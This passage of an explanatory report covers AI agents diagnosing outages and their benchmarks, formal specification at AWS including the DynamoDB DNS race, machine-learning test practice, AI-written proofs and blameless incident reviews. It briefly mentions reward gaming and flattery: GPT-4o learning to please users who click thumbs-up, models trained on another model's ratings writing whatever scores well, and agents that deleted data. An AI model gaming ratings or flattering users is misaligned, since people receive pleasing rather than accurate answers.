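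The agents are probably better than that last figure suggests. The researchers used cheap models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, with a budget of less than $8 per run. Each fault also disappeared by itself after four to twelve minutes, so an agent like Malhotra's, which took a median of 14 minutes to produce a first analysis, would usually have been too late to report anything. In one run, Claude Code found the right service but tried three other remedies before the correct rollback, which came too late to count. With five faults per run instead of 60, one agent handled 16.7% from start to finish, compared with none in the full test, though the shorter runs also differed in other ways.

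### What a test cluster leaves out

A planted fault has a known cause, and benchmark designers tend to choose faults whose cause an agent can find. For OpenRCA, three engineers began with 412 real failure records and removed 77 because the data was missing, contradicted the recorded cause or didn't reveal any cause. An on-call engineer can't discard such cases. A single planted fault also makes "root cause" a reasonable term, whereas most of the incidents described so far had several contributing factors. A benchmark from IBM and the model-testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) deducts points when a model names components beyond the true cause.

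A test cluster is also new, so it has no history. At Cloudflare, the query that produced the feature file worked only while its account couldn't see certain tables, and nobody had documented this. At Anthropic, a workaround from December 2024 was hiding a second bug. An agent in a benchmark never has to work out that a strange setting exists for a forgotten reason. It also doesn't have to deal with coincidences like the failure of Cloudflare's status page, or with people on other teams who know something relevant but haven't posted it.

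The scoring programs check whether requests succeed, how long they take and whether data is intact. These checks work for ordinary outages but would miss most of the silent failures described in earlier sections. An agent could get full marks on every test without having to notice that a sepsis alarm no longer fits its patients or that a chatbot has started to flatter people.

For *CloudIR-Bench*, Tran, Ha and colleagues (2026) collected 950 published reports of real incidents from Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Google Workspace, GitHub and Atlassian. They removed the cause and remedy from each report and asked models to supply them from a short summary. In a manual check of 375 predicted causes and 375 predicted remedies, 26.4% of the causes and 25.87% of the remedies were correct, and only seven of the causes precisely matched those in the reports.

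The models were fairly old (GPT-4.1 and two smaller open ones), but the task itself may be close to impossible. In one incident, customers couldn't attach files to support requests. The model suggested a failure in the backend, the API or the database, but the cause was a changed setting in a load balancer. Nothing in the summary pointed to the load balancer, so an experienced engineer from another company would probably have failed too, while someone at Google could have looked up that day's changes.

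### Whether better models will be enough

There is good evidence that the gap is closing. In Incident-Arena, which gave every model the same tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 37% of attempts and GPT-6 Astra passed 59%, averaged over all effort settings. Claude Opus 5 passed 36%, and its successor, Opus 5.5, passed 54% at a slightly lower cost. On OpenRCA, the best result has risen from 11.34% to 34.9%, achieved by Claude Opus 4.6 according to LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark results. Part of that gain may come from better software around the model.

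The newest models score at or near the maximum on the easiest kind of test. In Edge Delta's *RCA Bench*, every model gets the same packaged data and a command line, and GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon both score a perfect 1.000. However, Edge Delta sells monitoring software and designed the test itself. The scores also don't carry over to live systems. Kimi K2.5 scores 0.815 on RCA Bench but diagnosed only about 40% of the problems in SREGym, which uses live systems. Models still have room to improve on harder tests. Claude Opus 4.7 led the Artificial Analysis benchmark in May 2026 with 47%. In November, *DataTrace* (2026) reported that even strong models solve well under half of OpenRCA, and that evidence is lacking for a large share of the correct answers in a newer version of that test.

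The other view is that AI systems lack local history, which a better model wouldn't supply. Palcuie's experience supports this. Claude could explain key-value caches but didn't know that at Anthropic a jump in requests often means a cache has been lost. Tran and colleagues likewise attribute the poor remedies in their test partly to missing knowledge of the particular system, which the symptoms don't reveal.

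Giving models the incident history they may be missing has so far brought only a small measured benefit. When Tran and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 the five most similar past incidents from the same provider, its answers came somewhat closer to the real ones, more consistently for remedies than for causes. *Exploring LLM-based Agents for Root Cause Analysis* (2024), an earlier study of incidents at a large company, found no significant improvement from adding engineers' discussions of the incidents. Both studies tested older models. Past reports are also a much cruder aid than a guide to investigating one class of bug, and they tend to leave out what everyone involved already knew.

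The two explanations can both be true. Settling on the first anomaly and stopping too early are general weaknesses, and the newer models' results suggest that training can reduce them. A stronger model might also have checked the cache without a reminder, because it could infer the possibility from how such servers work. But it couldn't work out why nobody had tested a backup database unless someone had left some record of the reason. Someone has to write that down in a guide or a lessons file, and Palcuie worries that engineers who leave incidents to Claude will have less experience to record.

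A company could measure how much its past incidents help a model diagnose new ones. Malhotra's team has published a kit that turns a team's past incidents into guides for Claude. The company could build guides from its older incidents only, then have the same model diagnose more recent ones with and without them, using only the data available at the time of each incident. It should run the test on its own systems, because a good average result on other systems may not apply to them. Hu, Liu and Fu (2026) audited 16 diagnosis methods in *What a Pooled Leaderboard Does Not Say* and warn that a method's lead in a combined ranking doesn't show which systems it leads on.

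## Formal specifications and tests, at Amazon and in machine learning

On-call engineers, and the AI agents that now help them, start work after something has failed. A formal specification can expose a fault before anyone builds the system. It is a mathematically precise statement of what the system must do, written so that a program such as a model checker can check it. An engineer describes a simplified version of the system, called a model (unrelated to machine learning models), and the checker works through everything that could happen in it.

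### Two sales, one record

Suppose the yarn shop's stock record shows 10 balls of blue wool. Two customers each buy one at the same moment, and a separate process handles each sale. Each process reads the number in the record, then writes back that number minus one. After both sales the record should show 8.

The engineer writes down the starting state, the steps each process can take, and an invariant, a rule that must hold in every state. Here the invariant is that once both processes have finished, the record shows 8. The checker begins at the starting state, tries each step that could come next, and does the same from every new state until it finds no more. Processes A and B can interleave their steps in six orders:

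| Order of steps | Final record |
|---|---|
| A reads, A writes, B reads, B writes | 8 |
| B reads, B writes, A reads, A writes | 8 |
| A reads, B reads, A writes, B writes | 9 |
| A reads, B reads, B writes, A writes | 9 |
| B reads, A reads, A writes, B writes | 9 |
| B reads, A reads, B writes, A writes | 9 |

In four of the orderings, both processes read 10 before either writes, so both write 9 and the shop loses track of a sale. This is a race condition, a fault that depends on timing. The checker prints one of the bad orderings step by step. Ordinary tests could miss the fault for months, because the gap between a read and a write may last microseconds.

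The number of possible orders grows very fast. The steps of two processes with ten steps each can run in 184,756 orders, and those of three can run in about 5.6 trillion. Checking is still feasible because many orders pass through the same states, and a checker needs to explore each state only once. The yarn example has 12 states. Engineers still keep their models small, using two or three processes to represent thousands.

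The fix is to make the read and the write a single uninterruptible step. But if the engineer had modelled each sale as a single step from the start, while the real code used two, the checker would have passed a system that loses sales.

### What Amazon found with TLA+

Engineers at AWS have used model checking since 2011, at first mostly with TLA+, a specification language designed by the computer scientist Leslie Lamport. In *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (2015), Newcombe, Rath and colleagues reported that seven teams had applied it to ten large systems.

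One of the systems Amazon specified in TLA+ was DynamoDB, a database that keeps copies of customers' data in several data centres. The engineer who built its replication had already simulated network faults, run long stress tests and written informal proofs, which caught several bugs. Writing the specification took a couple more weeks. The model checker, running on ten machines, then found that a sequence of failures and recoveries could lose data. The shortest such sequence had 35 steps.

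In another case, an algorithm had a bug that got through several reviews and surfaced only after months of testing. An engineer spent two weeks learning TLA+ and specifying the algorithm, and the checker then found the bug in seconds. Colleagues already had a fix that had passed review. With that fix added to the specification, the checker found the same problem in a different sequence of events, and only a stronger fix passed the check.

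These success stories come from people who were promoting the method inside the company, and they don't include a count of the incidents that happened anyway. But Newcombe and colleagues were frank about the method's limits. When engineers asked how they could know that the code matched the verified design, Newcombe and colleagues answered, "we do not know". They also had no feasible way to model self-reinforcing slowdowns, such as those that occur when clients retry slow requests and add to the load.

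AWS's practice had changed considerably by 2025. Brooker and Desai report in *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS* that many engineers struggled with TLA+, which looks more like mathematics than code. In the 2015 account, people at every level learned it in two to three weeks, but some studied on evenings and weekends and were probably unusually keen. Since 2019 AWS has developed P, a language in which engineers describe a system as a set of machines that send each other messages. Its users include teams working on DynamoDB and the storage service S3.

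PObserve, a tool from 2023, partly addresses the question about code. It checks logs from a running system against the specification in P. It can only check events that have occurred, so it might not reveal a very rare race until after the race has caused damage.

Brooker and Desai also say that engineers are more willing to try a risky optimisation when they can check it, a benefit separate from finding bugs. By modelling how the Aurora database commits a transaction, AWS found a way to reduce the process from two network round trips to one and a half without making it less safe.

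### An empty address record

At 11:48 PM Pacific time on 19 October 2025, programs in AWS's Northern Virginia region could no longer find DynamoDB. Its entry in the domain name system (DNS), which translates names into the numerical addresses of machines, had become empty. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the empty entry to a race between automated processes.

A program called the DNS Planner regularly writes a new plan that lists which machines should receive DynamoDB's traffic. Three DNS Enactors, working independently in case one fails, put the plans into effect. An Enactor checks once, before it begins, that its plan is newer than the last one applied. It then works through a list of addresses, and when it has finished it deletes plans that are much older than its own. That night this happened:

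1. One Enactor made its check and started work, but unusual delays forced it to retry several addresses.
2. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer plans.
3. A second Enactor applied one of the newest plans to every address and began its clean-up.
4. The slow Enactor reached DynamoDB's main address and overwrote the new plan with its old one. Its check had been correct when it made it, but was now out of date.
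5. The second Enactor's clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now the active one, and every numerical address for DynamoDB disappeared with it.

The yarn shop lost a sale in the same way, because one process acted on data that another process had changed since the first one read it. The deletion also left the system in a state that no Enactor could repair. Engineers identified the DNS fault within 50 minutes and restored the record by hand at 2:25.

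DynamoDB was back in less than three hours, but the whole event lasted fourteen and a half. EC2, which rents out virtual servers, uses DynamoDB to track its physical machines. When DynamoDB returned, EC2 tried to re-register so many machines at once that registrations expired before it finished, which created more work. AWS had no established recovery procedure for this, and engineers eventually slowed incoming requests and restarted the overloaded servers. Newcombe and colleagues couldn't model this kind of self-sustaining slowdown. A specification of the DNS automation might have prevented the trigger, but it wouldn't have shown how badly EC2 recovers from losing DynamoDB.

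It is not public whether anyone had formally specified the DNS automation. AWS explains the race condition in detail without mentioning specifications. Brooker and Desai list DynamoDB among the products whose teams use P but don't list the components those teams modelled, and the TLA+ work of 2012 concerned replication. DynamoDB's engineers could have thoroughly checked how the database copies data without modelling how clients find the database.

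### The fault in a model, afterwards

Eleven days later a software developer, Younas (2025), reproduced the race from AWS's description in *Reproducing the AWS Outage Race Condition with a Model Checker*. Younas modelled one Planner and two Enactors and checked the model with Spin, another model checker. Spin stored 23,201 states and found a violation in which the fast Enactor applies plan 4 and starts cleaning up, the slow one applies plan 3, and the clean-up deletes plan 3. Checking a simple invariant, that nobody may delete the active plan, exposed the same sequence.

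In *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition* (2025), the computer scientist Murat Demirbas describes asking ChatGPT to translate this model into TLA+. The translation treated all of an Enactor's work as a single uninterrupted step, so no race could occur. When Demirbas split the work into separate steps for receiving a plan, applying it and cleaning up, the race appeared. An engineer modelling the system before the outage could easily have made the same simplification and found nothing wrong.

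Both modellers knew what they were looking for, as Younas acknowledges. In *Will there be a lesson learned on AWS 2025 East-1 Outage*, on the TLA+ mailing list, Andrew (2025) doubted that anyone outside Amazon had enough detail to reproduce the real bug. So the models show that a small specification can contain this kind of race, but not that AWS's engineers would have found it in advance.

Still, the method would have spared the engineers the hardest part, imagining an Enactor running unusually late, because a checker tries every possible delay. Most engineers, if asked for a rule about deleting plans, would probably say that the active one must stay. But a specification can find faults only in what someone has chosen to model, so they needed a reason to model this component at all, and with enough of its steps separated.

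### Schemas and a score for tests

Machine learning engineers can specify less in advance, since the behaviour comes from data, but they can at least specify what the data should look like. A schema lists the expected features, the type and range of each one, and how often a value may be missing. Software checks each new batch against the schema. In "The ML Test Score" (2017), Breck, Cai and colleagues at Google give the example of an adult's height, which is surely between one and ten feet. If a supplier switches from feet to centimetres, a height of 170 fails the check before any model trains on it.

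Engineers can draft a schema from statistics on past data, then correct it using what they know. A rule that each feature name may appear only once would have rejected Cloudflare's file. But a schema, like the drift monitors at hospitals, misses changes in what a value means.

The schema is one of 28 tests in the rubric, which draws on Google's experience of running such systems. Several of them match failures in earlier cases:

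| Test | A failure it addresses |
|---|---|
| A schema captures what features should look like | Cloudflare's duplicated features |
| Training and live code compute the same features | Yarn prices with tax in one and without it in the other |
| The team knows how quickly a model goes stale | Grocery forecasts that drifted over about a year |
| The model works well for each important group | Recommendations that get worse for a single country |

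The tests fall into four groups of seven, covering data, model development, infrastructure and monitoring. A team gets half a point for running a test by hand and documenting the result, and a full point for running it automatically. The final score is the lowest of the four group totals. A team with 5 for data, 4 for model development, 6 for infrastructure and 1 for monitoring therefore scores 1, although its average is 4. The scoring is deliberately harsh because good data checks don't make up for not knowing how the live model is performing.

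The score measures how much a team checks, not how often its system fails. The tests also come from the failures Google had seen by 2017, so none of them checks whether a model flatters people.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

A model can pass its tests and still behave unpredictably, because the tests don't determine what it learned. "Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process underspecified when it can produce many models that score equally well on held-out data but behave differently once deployed.

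They illustrate this with a standard model of epidemics. Early in an outbreak, the number of infected people grows roughly as

exp((*β* − 1/*D*) × *t*)

where *β* is the rate at which an infected person infects others, *D* is how many days an infection lasts and *t* is time in days. Early data can reveal only the difference *β* − 1/*D*. Take *β* = 0.3 with *D* = 10, and *β* = 0.4 with *D* = 5. Both give growth of 0.2 a day, so both fit the first weeks equally well. But in the standard equations the first outbreak peaks with about 30% of the population infected at once and the second with about 15%. More data from the early weeks wouldn't help anyone choose between them.

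Large models have millions of such undetermined choices. D'Amour and colleagues trained the same model repeatedly, changing only the random seed, which sets the arbitrary starting point of training. Versions of a model that detects eye disease in photographs of the retina scored almost the same on the usual test, but their scores differed more on pictures from a type of camera that was not in the training data. Versions of a model that predicts kidney injury from hospital records varied in how much their predictions depended on the time of day and the pattern of lab tests. Epic's first sepsis model had a related weakness because it relied on what doctors had ordered.

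The suggested remedy is to stress-test each property that matters in use, such as performing well on images from a new camera. These tests help, but someone has to think of testing with a new camera first, much as someone at AWS would have had to think of modelling the Enactors.

### Why nobody can fully specify a good answer

The most important property of a language model is that its answers are good. Engineers can formally state parts of this, such as that a reply has fewer than 100 words or that its code compiles. But even simple rules can reject good answers. For example, a rule against Thai in answers to English questions, written in response to the serving fault that put Thai characters in Claude's English answers, would reject the right answer to someone who asks, in English, how to write "thank you" in Thai.

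A correct formal rule would have to refer to what the person wanted, which the question only partly states, and to facts about the world that no specification contains. It would also have to settle how to weigh candour against kindness, and people disagree about that. OpenAI's written rule against flattery avoids these problems by using ordinary words and leaving a reader to judge each case. That reader can be another language model, but then "good" means whatever that model rates highly, and a model trained on those ratings may learn to write whatever scores well, as GPT-4o learned to please users who click thumbs-up.

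Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, similarly argues that in software generally, the nearer a layer is to its users, the harder it is to say what would make it correct. Keles compares software to a car, in which the engine has a well-defined job but no formula describes a good seat. In medicine, even the target can be disputed. At Mass General Brigham, version 2 of the sepsis model had a different accuracy under each of three standard definitions of sepsis.

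### What a proof rules out

Most of the failures at Cloudflare, Microsoft and the companies whose agents deleted data involved ordinary software rather than the quality of an answer. Precise rules are possible for ordinary software, and a proof that the software follows them covers every input, including those nobody thought to test. A proof can therefore rule out a whole class of faults, which no amount of testing can do.

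Proofs about code also catch faults that checking a model of the design would miss. For example, Claude Code was meant to delete old reasoning once. That design was sound, and a model checker would have passed it, but the code deleted reasoning on every later request.

The usual objection to formal verification has been the amount of work it takes. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) puts the verification of seL4, the core of an operating system, at about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for about 8,700 lines of code. AI is now taking over much of this work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude wrote proofs for 123 open-source libraries in a few weeks. The proof language was Rocq, whose small core program checks every step, so nobody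 has to trust Claude's reasoning.

The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of generated inputs and watch for crashes. The project turned 239 of these tests into statements of the form:

for every input smaller than 64 MB, the program exits normally

"Normally" means without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that programmers leave in their code). According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), each statement is about a compiled program for RISC-V, a type of processor. The program does one thing at a time, has a fixed amount of memory, and runs on a mathematical model of Linux. In some cases Claude first had to patch bugs, a few of which had gone unnoticed for years.

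The proofs do not show that the libraries are free of other bugs or that their results are correct. An image decoder that always returns a black square could satisfy the statement. Comparing the few weeks with seL4's 20 person-years is therefore a little unfair, because the seL4 proof shows that the code does exactly what its specification requires.

If Cloudflare's engineers had proved that the new proxy's file reader exits normally on every feature file, the proxy could not have crashed on the oversized file in the November outage. The old proxy would have met the same standard because it kept running, even though it gave every visitor a bot score of zero.

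Other projects go further. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents at Google DeepMind to prove security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal, including that the two parties to a conversation are who they appear to be. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the processor. People have to trust only those 26,000 lines, or 0.4% of the total, though that is still a lot to read carefully. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof about a complete Linux program on x86, a much more widely used type of processor than RISC-V.

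Bugs can remain in anything a proof assumes to be correct. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes a test in which 105 million runs of a verified program revealed no memory errors in the verified code but two bugs outside the proofs' scope. One, according to *log who watches the watchers*, was a buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. It was in the supporting software for Lean, the language the proofs were written in.

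A specification can also be wrong, and AI makes it easy to produce wrong ones. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example from a system that translates mathematics into Lean. The system received the false claim that if 3*ˣ* = 5, then 3*ˣ*⁺² = 51. (The answer is 9 × 5 = 45.) The translation declared *x* to be a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3*ˣ* = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable and the proof checker would be correct to accept it.

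Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, so they have a commercial interest in the view that specifications need experts, but they also cite measurements. In a benchmark of TLA+ specifications that AI models wrote for existing systems, nearly all had valid syntax, but conformance to the real code was around 46%. When asked to specify Etcd, a widely used data store, Claude essentially reproduced the specification from a well-known paper on the algorithm Etcd uses. This specification passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code.

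Language models can sometimes find bugs that break unwritten rules for how software should work. These bugs usually don't cause a crash that automated tools would detect. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compares four ways of using language models to look for them, of which the simplest worked best.

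## How incident reviews and shared records pass lessons on

An incident often reveals a failure that nobody had anticipated, so nobody had written a proof or test for it. A review afterwards is the usual way to pass the discovery on to people who weren't there.

### An eight that looked like a zero

The online marketplace Etsy (2016) published an example based on notes from a real review. An engineer called Phil had released a change that caused a nine-minute outage. At the meeting he apologised and said he hadn't been paying attention, and his colleagues were ready to write down "engineer error".

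The facilitator asked Phil to show everyone what he had done before the release. After two colleagues approved the code, Phil had waited for the automatic tests to finish and opened the results page, which he now put on the big screen. He read the number of failed tests as zero, but a colleague read it as eight. The page used small italic type with slashed zeros, so the two digits looked almost the same. Most people in the room had also seen a zero.

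If the meeting had ended with Phil's apology, the page would have stayed as it was, and the next engineer could have misread it too.

*Debriefing Facilitation Guide* (Allspaw, Evans and Schauenberg, 2016) describes how Etsy ran these meetings. The people closest to the incident draft a timeline from chat logs, graphs and records of what they did. Before the meeting, a facilitator who was not involved studies the incident and talks to whoever is most likely to feel blamed. The group then goes through the timeline in order. *Howie* (Maguire, Jones and Huerta Granda), a later guide from the incident analysis company Jeli, adds private interviews of 20 to 60 minutes, in which the interviewee should speak about five times as much as the interviewer. It also recommends drawing several timelines from different people's points of view, because a single tidy one tends to hide the false starts.

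Etsy's facilitators ask "how" more than "why" because "why" tends to make people defend themselves. They want to learn what made an action seem sensible at the time.

| Someone says | The facilitator asks |
|---|---|
| It seemed a little off | What exactly made you think so? |
| I decided to page the person on call | Have you ever decided not to in a similar situation? |
| Obviously I didn't want to do it that way | Is that obvious to everyone here? |

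At Cloudflare, asking responders why they suspected an attack would have brought up the status page, which happened to fail at the same time.

Such questions can also uncover tools that only one person uses. In a review led by one of the Howie authors, the investigator asked an engineer how they had noticed the source of the problem. The engineer had dealt with it so often that they had built a dashboard to warn them of it. When the others saw the dashboard, they started naming other parts of the system they considered unstable and watched closely.

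A wrong diagnosis deserves as much attention as a correct one. *How incidents can teach us about what's already working well* (Surfing Complexity) compares an expert's misdiagnosis to an optical illusion, which researchers study to learn how vision normally works. When the expert explains how they reached the wrong conclusion, everyone else can learn how they usually interpret the signals.

### Choosing the repairs

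In a one-hour meeting, Allspaw and colleagues would spend 35 to 40 minutes on the timeline. People who think of a fix write it down for later, because facts that emerge during the rest of the meeting often make it pointless. About two working days later, a few people who know the systems meet to decide which ideas are worth doing. Hurried fixes can make things worse. For example, Etsy warns that adding another graph to a dashboard makes the important graphs harder to spot.

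Maguire and colleagues want the managers who schedule the work to be present when the group agrees on changes, so that each change gets an owner and a realistic date. They would prefer a separate meeting to agree on changes, but concede that many organisations struggle to hold even one meeting. According to Google's *Postmortem Culture*, senior engineers at the company also check that each draft postmortem is complete and that the planned repairs have the right priority.

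The two companies disagree about what a review is for. Google wants it to produce effective preventive action. Allspaw and colleagues write that prevention isn't the goal, and they count a meeting as a success if at least one person learned something that will affect their work and at least half of those present would attend another. A review could pass that test even if the same outage happened again a week later. But a team that only counts completed repairs could also misjudge its progress, because it might fix the exact fault and learn nothing about the conditions behind it. Under either approach, somebody has to check months later whether the changes were made and whether they worked. Anthropic, for example, still lacked some of its promised evaluations when Claude's answers declined again.

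### Whether blamelessness lets people off

John Allspaw made the best-known case for blameless reviews in a 2012 post for Etsy, which he reprinted on his site, Kitchen Soap, as *Learning from Failure at Etsy*. In a blameless review, engineers can describe what they did, saw, expected and assumed without fear of punishment. Allspaw argues that engineers who expect punishment keep quiet about these details. Managers then know less about how people really work, so the hazards stay in place and someone else makes the same mistake.

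Google writes its postmortems on the assumption that everyone involved meant well and acted properly on the information they had. At a company-wide meeting in 2014, thousands of employees applauded an engineer for immediately rolling back their own release, which had taken down a critical service for four minutes. Google credits its postmortem culture with reducing outages but gives no figures.

Stay SaaSy's *Blameful Post-Mortems* objects that software companies borrowed blamelessness from aviation and medicine, where accidents are rare and terrible and a person who admits a mistake might face criminal charges. Most software incidents are mild and frequent. An engineer who causes a five-minute outage risks at worst a slightly lower performance rating, and no regulator makes sure that repairs happen. The post argues that under these conditions, blamelessness keeps people from hearing what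 they most need to hear, that they were responsible for the failure and must change something.

Medicine had a similar argument earlier. Wachter and Pronovost argued in *Balancing "no blame" with accountability in patient safety* (2009) that hospitals should hold individuals to account as well as fix systems. Pronovost said in Claims Journal's *Preventing Medical Errors* (2009) that a decade of not blaming individuals had encouraged doctors to disclose errors, but that mistakes continued even where hospitals had made systems safer and counselled staff. Their main concern was doctors who break established safety rules, for example by not cleaning their hands, rather than doctors who make errors such as misreading a screen.

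Allspaw replies that engineers are still accountable, because they have to help design the repair and teach their colleagues how to avoid the mistake. The slides for *The Elephant in the Blameless War Room*, a 2021 USENIX conference talk, likewise define accountability as responsibility for future reliability and keep it separate from performance reviews.

Stay SaaSy would fire anyone who hides information. That threat may work for facts that a manager can check in a log, but it can't work for what Phil believed he saw on the results page, because only Phil knows that. Blamelessness is most valuable for this kind of information. The objection is stronger for repairs. If a team agrees to fix something and forgets, its manager can see the missed date without anyone's confession, so holding the team to the deadline doesn't discourage candour.

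Broken rules are harder to judge. Few people would defend the engineer in Stay SaaSy's example, who releases code during a freeze to impress reviewers. But Allspaw and colleagues write that experienced engineers sometimes skip a procedure because following it exactly would go badly. To respond fairly, a company needs an honest account that shows which kind of violation occurred.

A blameless policy also doesn't remove the urge to blame. TechBeacon's *Blameless postmortems don't work* recommends being "blame-aware", which means admitting the urge and then moving the discussion past it. It describes a company where a senior vice president held weekly meetings at which managers had to explain outages and take responsibility for them. The managers competed to blame one another, and their teams' reviews became a place to collect evidence for doing so.

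### One cause or several

Google's reviewers ask whether a postmortem's "root cause" is deep enough, although the chapter describing these reviews also mentions several contributing causes. Stay SaaSy goes further and insists that every incident is primarily the fault of one person or team, reasoning that blaming several teams is the same as blaming none.

"How Complex Systems Fail" (1998), a short treatise by the physician Richard Cook that many reliability engineers know, argues that a complex system always contains hidden flaws, but that its defences, including the people who run it, usually keep those flaws from causing harm. In Cook's view, an accident happens only when several flaws combine, so naming one as the root cause misdescribes the accident.

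The STELLA report (2017) came out of a workshop at which engineers from several companies, including Etsy and IBM, compared outages they had been through. It introduced the term "dark debt" for weaknesses that come from unforeseen interactions between parts of a system. Engineers often know about ordinary technical debt and can plan to fix it, but they discover dark debt only when it causes a failure. The report also stressed that each engineer's picture of a system is incomplete and partly out of date. One remedy comes from Etsy's review of a complicated outage, in which the facilitator asked each engineer to draw how the system was supposed to work. Together, the drawings were more complete than any one engineer's.

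Some arithmetic shows what is at stake. Suppose an outage needs three independent conditions, each of which is present on 10% of days. It will happen on

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

of days, or about once in 1,000. Making any one condition half as common cuts this to once in 2,000 days, and it makes no difference which one. The best argument for naming a single cause is that a team may have time for only one repair. But in that case it should choose the cheapest repair, or the one that would also prevent other incidents. The condition that came last, which is where Palcuie says Claude's draft postmortems tend to put the blame, has no special claim.

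An incident such as an expired security certificate can seem dull and appear to have only one cause. According to Maguire and colleagues, it can still deserve a closer look because other factors usually contributed.

### Average repair time

Many companies use mean time to repair to judge whether they are getting better at handling incidents. The VOID reports, which analyse a public collection of incident write-ups from hundreds of companies, advise against this because most incidents are short and a few are very long, so the average depends mainly on the few long ones.

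Suppose a team has ten incidents in a quarter, nine lasting 30 minutes and one lasting ten hours. Their mean duration is 87 minutes. If the next quarter's ten incidents last 60 minutes each, the mean falls by 31%, but a typical incident now lasts twice as long.

A longer record helps less than one might hope. If the standard deviation of the durations is one and a half times their mean, which is plausible for such uneven data, then reliably detecting a true improvement of 10% requires about

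2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1.5 / 0.1)² ≈ 3,500

incidents in each period. Few companies have that many, and by the time they did, they would be running a different system. Surfing Complexity makes the same objection to estimates of how many outages a project would prevent, and regards them as useful for persuading managers but not for learning anything.

Even a precise average could mislead, because a team that learns from its easy incidents stops having them, which leaves the harder ones and raises the average. Maguire and colleagues suggest tracking who opens a report and how long after the incident they open it. These records can show that a report went unread, but not that its readers learned anything.

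### Rehearsing an old outage

An on-call engineer sees a limited number of incidents, so some companies let people practise on incidents that others handled. In Google's Wheel of Misfortune exercise, engineers act out an incident from an old postmortem to train newcomers, and the person who led the original response attends to make it realistic. Google's teams also hold reading clubs for postmortems, which may be months or years old. Allspaw and colleagues cite research by the psychologists Gary Klein and Robert Hoffman, who argued that hearing such stories can partly substitute for direct experience.

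A speaker can also tell the story of an outage and have the audience diagnose it step by step. Underwood (2021) did this in *Nothing to Recommend It*, a talk at a conference of reliability engineers, by stopping for quiz questions. The story was based on a real outage, but Underwood disguised the details by setting it at an imaginary yarn shop.

An engineer called Gabi hears from the support team that customers have been complaining about "weird" search results for several days, and from the finance team that revenue is down. The audience has to guess what connects the two reports, from options that include a faulty new model, a fault in serving, a model that hasn't been retrained, and a problem with global supply chains.

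Gabi asks around and learns that the model's settings haven't changed, that it has trained on recent data, and that its features match those on the live site. This makes the first three options unlikely. Gabi and a colleague then compare 100,000 searches from that day with 100,000 from four weeks earlier and find that the searches have changed. People want lighter yarn in the warm weather, and the shop's best supplier of light yarn has run out of almost everything. The model can recommend only what is in stock, so its suggestions look odd and sales fall.

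Underwood admits that the right answer wasn't very plausible, so it is useful to have seen it before. An engineer who remembers the story may check the stock and the weather before rebuilding a sound model. The story also contains a trap, because Gabi and the colleague looked at customers' searches without carefully anonymising them. Listeners who spotted the privacy risk got the second question fully right.

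Even this simple story has more than one contributing factor, since warm weather would have been good for sales if the supplier had been able to deliver. But it is much tidier than a real outage, because the clues arrive in a helpful order and all of them matter. Cloudflare's responders, by contrast, lost time to a coincidence. A team could make the exercise harder by adding false leads from the original incident if somebody recorded them, which is another reason to keep wrong guesses in a postmortem.

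### Rockets and heart surgery

Software companies have published little that measures whether they learn from failure. Researchers in other fields have tried to measure this, and the results of two well-known studies seem at first to conflict.

In "Failing to Learn?" (2010), Madsen and Desai studied organisations that launch rockets into orbit. They examined separately how each organisation's past successes and past failures related to its later chance of failing. Organisations learned more from failures than from successes, and what they learned from failures faded more slowly. The size of a failure and the organisation's earlier experience also affected how much it learned.

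KC, Staats and Gino (2013) looked at individuals in "Learning from My Success and from Others' Failure". They followed 71 heart surgeons through more than 6,500 operations with a new technique over ten years. Surgeons learned more from their own successes than from their own failures. With colleagues' operations it was the other way round, and they learned more from the failures. The researchers' explanation is that people tend to put their own failures down to circumstances and other people's to something the person did. (Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in 2025 after finding misconduct in other papers, which Gino denies.)

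These results are compatible, because the surgeon responsible for a failure may learn little from it while the rest of the department learns a good deal, and the department then improves. If the same is true of engineers, a postmortem is most useful to people who had no part in the incident, which supports Google's practice of sharing reports as widely as it can.

It is uncertain how far either result applies to machine learning systems. Both studies were observational, so surgeons with more failures may have differed in other ways, such as the patients they took on. The outcomes were also much clearer. A rocket's failure to reach orbit is obvious, and the organisation may spend months finding the cause. A missed sepsis case at Michigan Medicine was much harder to see, and an organisation can't learn from a failure it hasn't noticed. Surgeons in one hospital also share equipment and can question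 each other, unlike outsiders reading a public postmortem.

### Other companies' incidents

Readers of another company's postmortem often decide that the same failure couldn't happen to them. Surfing Complexity describes research by Cook and David Woods on a chemical fire at an American factory. The company had already had a similar fire at an overseas plant. The American workers knew about it but believed the overseas workers were less skilled and less careful. After their own fire, people at the factory blamed the lower skills of the shift on duty. When PocketOS lost its database, many readers similarly concluded that its founder had been foolish. Some of the criticism may have been fair, but it wouldn't help readers find forgotten tokens in their own files.

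Published reports also leave out a lot. *Leveraging LLMs for Structured Information Extraction and Analysis from Cloud Incident Reports* (Chu, Ilager and colleagues, 2026) used language models to extract the main facts from 3,087 AWS, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud reports. The models got 75% to 95% of basic details right, such as the service and the times, depending on the provider. That is accurate enough to help build a searchable index. But the researchers extracted causes only from Azure's 127 reports, about 4% of the total, and AWS's reports averaged 151 words. An index of such reports can show when a service failed, but often can't show how anyone found the cause.

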